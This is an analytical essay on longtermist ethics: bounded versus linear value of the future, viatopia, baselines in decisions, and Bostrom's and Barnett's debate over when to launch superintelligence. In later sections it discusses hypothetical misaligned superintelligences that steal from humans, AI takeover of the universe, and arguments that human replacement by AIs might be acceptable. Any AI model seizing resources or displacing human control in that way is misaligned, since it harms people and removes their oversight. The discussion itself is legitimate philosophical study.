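On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores almost nothing, however well it treats its people. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this looks fanatical.

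On most linear views, size wouldn't be enough either. Forethought argues that a few ways of using matter and energy probably produce far more value than almost all the others, so even a universe full of ordinary happy people might score badly. Human experience provides little evidence for this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though Forethought suspects he was exaggerating. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Neither is much evidence about minds that engineers might one day design. A better argument is that we don't know how large the gap is, and even a 10% chance that the best use is a million times better than an ordinary one makes the expected gap enormous.

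A ceiling on value does little to raise common-sense utopia's score if it applies to the universe as a whole. The universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, or even infinite, and it probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity would add only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over so small a range, so the value of humanity's contribution would still grow almost in proportion to its size.

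We can check this with the earlier formula, in which a civilisation that uses the resources of *R* Suns well achieves *R*/(*R* + *K*) of the maximum. Suppose other civilisations already use *B* Suns well. The value humanity adds is then

*RK* / ((*B* + *K*)(*B* + *R* + *K*)).

If *B* is much larger than *R*, this is almost exactly proportional to *R*. For example, if *K* is a tenth of a Sun and *B* is 10³⁰, using all 10²² stars in the affectable universe adds about 10²² times as much value as using one. The score depends only on the ratio of these two amounts, even though both are so small compared with the ceiling that one could conclude that nothing humanity does matters much to the universe.

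*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) shows more generally that if a large enough population exists whatever we do, a wide range of views that don't simply add up value, including average utilitarianism, give the same verdicts as some view that does. Suppose 10²⁴ beings elsewhere have an average well-being of 5. Adding *n* people with a well-being of 8 raises the average by about 3*n*/10²⁴, so adding twice as many people raises it by about twice as much. Someone who cares only about the average could therefore regard confinement as an enormous loss if the settlers would have been happier than those other beings, and as fortunate if they would have been less happy.

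A view that puts a ceiling on value gives common-sense utopia a high score only if the ceiling is fairly low and applies only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such a view can rank one option above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. The score also depends on whether the view limits good and bad things separately and then adds the results, or subtracts the bad from the good and applies a single limit to what remains.

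The table applies the same formula, again with *K* at a tenth of a Sun. The calculation assumes that all stars are alike and that common-sense utopia uses one of them perfectly. In the settled universe, one star out of 10²² produces misery and the rest are used as well as possible.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Settled universe with one miserable star |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | almost 1 |
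| Ceiling on the whole universe | about 10⁻²² | almost 1 |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, good and bad limited separately | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling on humanity's difference, one limit on good minus bad | 0.91 | almost 1 |

In the third row, one miserable star cancels nearly all the good in the universe, because a single star of either kind reaches 91% of the limit for that kind. On this view, confinement is about ten times as good as near-perfect settlement.

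The view in the last row has a different problem, though it looks more sensible. A future could contain a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them, making it no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise its score to 0.91. And if there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may favour extinction.

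The authors conclude that the views on which common-sense utopia scores well are a narrow and implausible group. These views do make up a small part of the table, but we shouldn't judge how likely a view is by counting its rivals. Defenders of the linear view in the first row also have to explain the fanatical gamble, and someone could reasonably find the sudden jump in the last row easier to accept.

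People who are unsure which view is right can't simply average the scores, because averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. In an example from MacAskill, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence over everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that absurd, and tentatively prefer methods that give unbounded views more weight.

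### From under 1% to 5–10%

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay he wrote with Moorhouse, some of its arguments later moved him closer to 10%. After analysing them in more depth, he lowered the estimate slightly, to 5–10%.

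The estimate rose because a small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers look for those arrangements. People might likewise work out what is best and aim for it.

The authors doubt that most people would. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two classical utilitarians who agreed on everything else could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

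They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

But trade is much less useful between groups that both want as much of the universe as possible. Trade also creates opportunities for blackmail. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. On views that weigh suffering heavily, carrying out a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. The paper estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

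The 5–10% figure is a personal judgement, not a result calculated from these arguments. Still, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% makes survival ten times as valuable. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, it also reduces the value of perfecting the future from 396 times that of ensuring survival to 36 times.

### Is the gamble a fair test?

Someone could think eutopia would be vastly better than common-sense utopia and still refuse to risk everyone's lives for it, for reasons unrelated to how good the outcomes are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the scale concerns which prospect is better, not which one anybody should choose. We can hope for the riskier prospect and still think it wrong to impose the risk on other people. It may help to imagine that nature has already set the odds and ask which odds would be better news.

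That reply doesn't help people who think that risk makes a prospect worse in itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended rules that let people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose someone squares the probability of the better outcome, so that a 50% chance of eutopia is worth only a quarter of eutopia to them. If they think common-sense utopia is also worth a quarter, they will find it as good as the gamble, and the scale will wrongly score it at a half. The independence condition excludes this way of weighing risk, so the scale can't represent it correctly.

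But this sort of risk aversion can't explain the largest disagreements. If common-sense utopia is worth 10⁻²² of the best future, someone who squares the probability will still prefer the gamble if the chance of eutopia is above one in 100 billion. To give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8, they would have to raise the probability to about the 227th power. Most people who would accept only very good odds probably don't believe that value is linear.

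Another worry is that, as MacAskill says, we should assume we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". This is a serious problem for an estimate like 5–10%. If the best feasible future were ten times better than he imagines, the scores of ordinary futures would all fall by a factor of ten, even though those futures would be no worse. But the ratios between their scores would stay the same, so the scale can still help us compare common-sense utopia with, say, a poorer version of the same society.

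As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, a future can fall far short of the best and still be wonderful in absolute terms. Torres's billion good years would be such a future. So even if everything we value scores close to zero on a scale, the scale may not be faulty.

The objection is stronger against linear value, because its scores imply that certain gambles are worth taking. If value is linear, a one in 10²¹ chance of eutopia, with near-certain extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this unbelievable has a good reason to reject linear value, but not to reject the scale itself.

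The two authors think our intuitions here are unreliable. People tend to believe that one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then want something else once they have it. Common-sense utopia may look nearly ideal for the same reason. But people may also keep wanting more because they fail to appreciate what they have. If so, a civilisation that always felt something was missing might be wrong about that.

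### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, it may be better to aim for a position from which people could find it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls such a position a viatopia. A society there hasn't yet found the best future but is heading towards something close to it. MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but gets a good education to keep her options open.

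MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but many past utopias now look like nightmares. Protopians (the term comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly) solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks the protopian approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, as he expects with superintelligence.

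A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also preserve a wide range of possible futures and help people reflect on their values. The list is provisional, and parts of it conflict. MacAskill wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but greater stability also makes mistakes in their design harder to correct.

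Whether a society is confined permanently therefore matters more than how much territory it holds. A society that stayed in the Solar System for a thousand years while deciding what to do could be a viatopia, but not if it banned departure forever, unless a near-best future was possible at home. A viatopia's score also depends on where it is likely to lead. If a modest society has a 60% chance of reaching the best feasible future and otherwise dies out, it scores 0.6. That is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia on a linear view, but worse on a view where common-sense utopia scores 0.8. Aiming for viatopia lets people postpone the argument about which future is best, but they still have to agree that the best future is worth searching for.

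### Nearby stars for some values, distant ones for others

*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, develops the idea of trade between people who want different parts of the universe. It divides values into mundane ones, such as raising children or going to parties, and exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values mostly concern events near Earth and in the near future. Exotic values depend on totals, and nearly all the resources that could increase those totals are far away.

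The author imagines the universe as layers around Earth. The innermost is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty. The next few add longer lives, abundance and redesigned bodies. Farther out are virtual worlds and minds unlike ours, followed by beings designed to have the highest possible welfare. The outermost might contain nobody, only matter arranged to serve the values we would hold after ideal reflection.

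In the essay's simple model of the bargain, mundane values weight nearby resources 100 times as heavily as distant ones, and exotic values do the reverse. If the two sides split everything equally, each gets 50.5 out of a possible 101 points, but each gets 100 if the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant.

The size of the reachable universe makes the bargain look even better. A total utilitarian who gives up the Milky Way loses one of 20 billion reachable galaxies. On the bounded view used above, ten stars are enough to reach 99% of the maximum value.

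In this future, other minds would use the distant resources to serve values that some humans hold, under an agreement shaped by human values. People who chose to live around one star could then be content without wasting the rest of the endowment. To someone on Earth, though, this might look exactly like permanent disempowerment, because humans would live near home while other minds used everything else.

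The author puts the chance of a future like this at about 5%, by multiplying rough estimates for four conditions:

- 75% that resources go to the values that care most about them
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when this happens
- 45% that they still want different resources by then
- 30% that the arrangement lasts

Any of these could fail. Mundane values might become less modest, for instance if people began competing to own the most galaxies. A misaligned AI might also want the distant stars for itself.

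One commenter objects that some people's ideal worlds are unacceptable to others. For example, a person who sees wild nature as full of terrible suffering can't share Earth with someone who would find an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author answers that people with the first view usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would care far more about what happens in distant galaxies than on Earth. They might therefore accept a deal that leaves Earth wild, but the animals there would still suffer. Dividing up territory is even less likely to satisfy people whose values concern how others behave anywhere in the universe.

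The author also wants "firewalls" to prevent people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning. By most standards of welfare, those people would have worse lives than the beings farther out. To make up for this, the author suggests moving them outwards when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection. But people who don't know about the outer layers can't object to the division, so their contentment would be poor evidence that it was fair.

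## When the baseline changes what one should choose

For people who only want to maximize expected value, the baseline doesn't affect any decision, because changing it shifts the value of every option by the same amount. A flourishing Solar System can be a triumph on one baseline and an almost total loss on another, yet these people would have no reason to act differently. The baseline affects their choices only if they also care about something else, such as who gets hurt or what would be fair.

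### Why a shared baseline cancels out

Suppose an option can lead to outcomes worth *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Its expected value is

*V* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

Now choose a baseline *b* and treat each outcome as a gain or loss relative to it. The expected gain is

*p*₁(*v*₁ − *b*) + *p*₂(*v*₂ − *b*) + … = *V* − *b*,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every option's figure drops by the same *b*, so the highest is still the highest. Dividing every figure by the same positive number doesn't change the order either, so scoring futures as a fraction of the best achievable one can't by itself alter a choice.

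The result also holds for some baselines that depend on luck. People often compare what happened with the best they could have done in hindsight. That baseline changes if an asteroid is on its way, but by the same amount for every option. As long as the choice doesn't affect the chance of an asteroid, the option with the least expected regret also has the greatest expected value.

The proof fails if each option has its own baseline. Suppose one plan raises living standards from 100 to 110, while another starts with a disaster that cuts them to 20, followed by a recovery to 60. If we measure the first plan from 100 and the second from 20, the second gains 40 and the first only 10, but that is no reason to choose the second plan.

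### Five ways a baseline can matter

Many people think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit. Suppose a new rocket programme would benefit its passengers by 100 units and harm people near the launch site by 40. Someone who counts harms three times as heavily as benefits compares 100 with 120 and rejects the programme. But if the rockets are already flying, closing the programme takes 100 from the passengers and gives 40 to the neighbours. If closure counts as harming the passengers, the same person compares 40 with 300 and keeps the programme open. The choice is between the same two worlds each time, and whether closure counts as a harm depends on which of the accounts discussed earlier is right.

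Loss aversion has a similar effect if we treat it as a moral principle rather than a psychological bias. Suppose losses count double, and the options are a future worth 100 for certain or an even chance of 250 or nothing. With a baseline of zero, there are no losses, and the gamble scores 125 to the certain future's 100. With a baseline of 100, the gamble scores −25 and the certain future scores zero, so the certain future is better. With a baseline of 250, there are no gains, and the gamble is better again, at −250 to −300. The principle changes the choice only when the baseline lies between the possible outcomes. People who compare the future with extinction and people who compare it with the full cosmic endowment could therefore both choose the gamble, while people who compare it with confinement choose the certain future.

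A third possibility is to choose the option under which the largest complaint any one person has is as small as possible. The baseline determines how large each complaint is. For example, Mina and Karl's welfare might depend on which of two policies a government adopts.

| | Mina | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25 | 35 |
| First policy | 50 | 20 |
| Second policy | 30 | 30 |

The second policy is better if we compare each person's outcome with their situation now, because Karl loses only 5 under it rather than 15, and Mina gains under both. The first policy is better if we compare outcomes with what each person could have had, because Karl falls short by 10 under it, while Mina falls short by 20 under the second. People who will never exist have no complaint on either comparison, which is why this approach gives so little weight to unsettled galaxies.

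Whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe can also change what one should choose if a rule depends on that label. Suppose a government has a policy of never accepting more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, and it must either ban interstellar travel forever or allow an expansion that carries a 5% risk of extinction. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the policy requires the ban. If losing most of the expected value also counts, as on Greaves's definition, the ban may itself be certain to bring about an existential catastrophe, in which case the policy permits neither option.

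*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models another kind of threshold, the level of catastrophic risk above which a state's best response to its rival is to pause work on superintelligence. The paper uses a risk of 15%, which includes outcomes such as permanent loss of human control, and notes that median forecasts for extinction are often around 5%. If a state's threshold were 10%, pausing would be its best response at 15% but not at 5%. But a threshold based on weighing costs and benefits should change with the definition of catastrophe, because the broader category includes milder outcomes. It would be a mistake to compare a threshold calculated for extinction with the probability of something less bad.

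In bargaining, the baseline is what each side gets if the talks fail. A common rule gives each side its baseline and splits the rest equally. If two groups are dividing 100 galaxies and neither gets anything without a deal, each receives 50. If one group could seize 60 without a deal and leave the other with nothing, it receives those 60 plus half of the remaining 40, and the split is 80 to 20.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that decides whether to trade with humans or steal from them. If people can move between rival AIs, each AI has a reason to limit how much it takes, because its victims might leave. Competition would improve humanity's fallback, though it wouldn't help against an AI with no rivals. Even with competition, the rule may be better at predicting the bargain than at justifying it, since most of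 us don't think a stronger army entitles its owner to a larger fair share.

### A safe Solar System or a gamble on the stars

In an example invented for this report, option A guarantees confinement, worth 1. Option B leads to extinction, worth 0, with probability *q*, and otherwise to settlement, worth *R*.

B has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*R*, so it is better than A if *q* is below 1 − 1/*R*. On a linear view with *R* = 1,000, B is better if the risk of extinction is below 99.9%. On a bounded view with *R* = 1.2, B is better only if the risk is below about 16.7%.

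Using settlement as the baseline makes A look much worse, because A now loses *R* − 1 for certain. But B has a chance *q* of losing *R*, so its expected loss is *qR*. B is better if *qR* is less than *R* − 1, which gives the same limit on *q* as before.

If only existing people count, *R* is irrelevant, and the choice depends on how good the rest of their lives would be under B compared with A. If settlement begins long after they have died and changes nothing for them, B endangers them for no benefit, so no risk is acceptable, however many galaxies their descendants might have filled. If B's technology would double the value of their remaining lives, they should accept a risk of up to 50%.

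The table gives the highest acceptable risk on each view. In the right-hand column, falling below what A offers counts double.

| View | Losses and gains count equally | Losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, *R* = 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Bounded, *R* = 1.2 | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Existing people only, B doubles the value of their lives | 50% | 33.3% |
| Existing people only, B changes nothing for them | 0% | 0% |

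Moral loss aversion hardly changes the acceptable risk on the linear view but nearly halves it on the bounded one. The choice between the two views matters far more than loss aversion does on either.

The choice also depends on facts about option A. If staying at home carried a 10% risk of extinction, the limit on the bounded view would rise from 16.7% to 25%. "The status quo" can mean the baseline, which cancels out when we compare options, or it can mean one of the options, whose actual value we need to know. People who disagree about how fast to build advanced AI often confuse these two meanings.

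### Waiting a thousand years

Nesov expects AIs to leave humanity a tiny share of the universe if development continues as it is. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he suggests that humanity could get far more by waiting, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years, and he thinks most arguments about speed use the wrong timescale. By Ord's figures, a delay that short would put almost none of the universe out of reach.

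Here, caution keeps the galaxies available and haste leads to something like confinement at best, whereas in the invented gamble the safe option was confinement. If Nesov is right that humanity has only a 5–10% chance of keeping a large share of the universe without a delay, someone with a linear view should favor waiting as long as humanity has a better chance than that of surviving the delay and then keeping most of the universe.

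Something else might destroy humanity during a pause on AI. Nesov replies that almost all the risks on such timescales are of our own making, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause could probably control the others as well. Enforcing a pause would be some evidence of that ability, but other risks may be harder to control. Inspectors can look for enormous data centres, whereas a small laboratory might be enough to engineer a pandemic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

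Nesov thinks the main remaining argument for speed is that people alive now could get better health and much longer lives. But he doubts that many people take it seriously, because few of them sign up for cryonics, the storage of bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology can revive them. One commenter on his essay objects to cryonics because the revived person might be a copy without the original's first-person experience, and because the storage might not survive a period of upheaval. Nesov replies that the containers lose only about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so staff need to top them up only every few days or weeks. His reply addresses short power cuts, but not the possibility that the revived person would be a copy.

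### Ageing is part of the status quo

Without new medicine, nobody alive today would survive a thousand-year wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what existing people should want if they consider only how long and how well they live. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and that the rest of us will die within decades if nothing changes. The status quo is therefore also bad for us, so when Bostrom writes that "the baseline is not safe", he is correcting the value assigned to the status quo as one of the options.

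Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient whose disease will otherwise kill her. The roulette player and the patient will both die eventually, but only the patient can live longer by taking the risk.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when

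(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. This has the same form as the invented gamble, with 1,400/40 = 35 in place of *R*. The result depends heavily on the assumed medicine. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Cryonics would also lower the limit, but not by much unless it were likely to work. Suppose everyone could use it and it had a 5% chance of giving each person another 1,400 years. People who waited could expect an average of 110 more years of life instead of 40, and the acceptable risk from AI would fall to 92%. With a 50% chance of success, it would fall to 47%.

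A choice between launching AI now and never launching it leaves out the option of making it safer first. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it is down to about 3%, because each year of waiting removes more of the remaining risk.

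These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. For 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the number his daily figure implies. Most people's deaths are still decades away, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies. With the actual death rate in the formula, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to roughly a decade. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends only on the two life expectancies.

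The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that a frail person with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 48%. A young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying this year would do better to wait another year unless the risk is below about 0.3%.

Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would probably make the launch earlier.

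The best launch date depends on who counts as worst off. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live longer. This makes a normal lifespan the baseline. Old people have already reached it, while the young could lose decades, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which new medicine and a better world might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

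Bostrom's limits apply only to the risk of extinction. He says the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, plausibly up to 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If AIs took the rest of the universe but gave living people good medicine and a pleasant Solar System, the permanent disempowerment that Nesov dreads would count as a success by this standard.

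### What existing people care about

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy, or the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He added that he had left out the wish for humanity to survive, which later work might address. That omission matters because a person-affecting view can count existing people's wishes about the future even if it doesn't count future people.

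One critic suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The critic was confident that practically all of them would call it a catastrophe, which they shouldn't if only the welfare of living people mattered. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations large debts. Both can be right, because people may be unwilling to spend much on the future but also unwilling to risk all of it for their own benefit.

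The same critic argued that earlier generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had an elixir with a 4% chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing them all. If people had 40 years left on average, using it would have raised their life expectancy, but it would probably have ended humanity. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody born since would have had a complaint about never existing.

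In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can agree to the risk of her own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk. Häggström thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. But even a majority couldn't consent on behalf of the people who voted against the launch. A dying person could likewise complain about a majority that voted to wait. The two complaints have equal weight if all that matters is how many years each person loses, but not if killing is worse than failing to save.

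To add that distinction to the simple model, suppose each year of life that AI takes from people counts *w* times as much as a year it gives them. Launching is acceptable if the risk is below 1,360/(1,360 + 40*w*). At *w* = 10 the limit is still 77%, and even at *w* = 100 it is 25%. So a moderate preference for avoiding harm can't justify much caution if a successful launch would really give people 1,360 extra years. An absolute duty not to risk people's lives without their consent would rule out the launch however small the risk.

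Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as his overall view, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Much of Häggström's worry is that people can easily quote Bostrom's limits without those qualifications.

### If AIs inherit the universe

For people who do count future generations, Bostrom's 2003 argument seemed decisive, because it implied that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that this reasoning applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AIs that killed us would presumably build a civilisation and might settle the cosmos. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive but not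 necessarily for the long-run future.

Barnett therefore weighs the risk to living people against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. With 8 billion people alive, a one-point reduction saves 80 million lives in expectation, while about 62 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all those deaths, we estimate that a one-point reduction justifies a delay of about 15 months. Bostrom's 2003 argument would justify a delay roughly 8 million times as long.

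That estimate gives no weight to who controls the universe afterwards. A commenter, Denkenberger, objected that the long run can be ignored only if a universe run by AIs would be worth the same as one run by humans, to within one part in a billion or less. Barnett answered that stopping an AI takeover might only delay the end of human control, and that the delay would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that the stakes are still astronomical unless the eventual loss of control is certain. If humanity has a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently, and 10²³ lives depend on it, the expected difference is 10¹⁴ lives, over 10,000 times the present population.

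Denkenberger does the arithmetic correctly but assumes that human control is better. Someone with no idea whether humans or AIs would do more good could expect the difference to average zero, however large it might turn out to be. Denkenberger says the vast majority of people think an AI takeover would make the universe worse, while Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that machines can't have moral value. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay depends on ethical assumptions that aren't strictly utilitarian, though it accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay if AIs wouldn't be conscious or would cause immense suffering.

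Replacement isn't guaranteed either. Toby Tremlett pointed out in the same discussion that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AIs could survive on their own. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too. That would be as final as Barnett's asteroid, at least for intelligence from Earth, and the original argument for caution would apply in full.

Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. But if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix what went wrong.

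Under Bostrom's preferred course, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years while researchers tested it. He thinks safety work would be most productive during the pause, because researchers could study the real system without full exposure to its danger. He also warns that a pause could become a permanent ban. For someone with a linear view, that might be the worst result of caution, since humanity might then never leave the Solar System.
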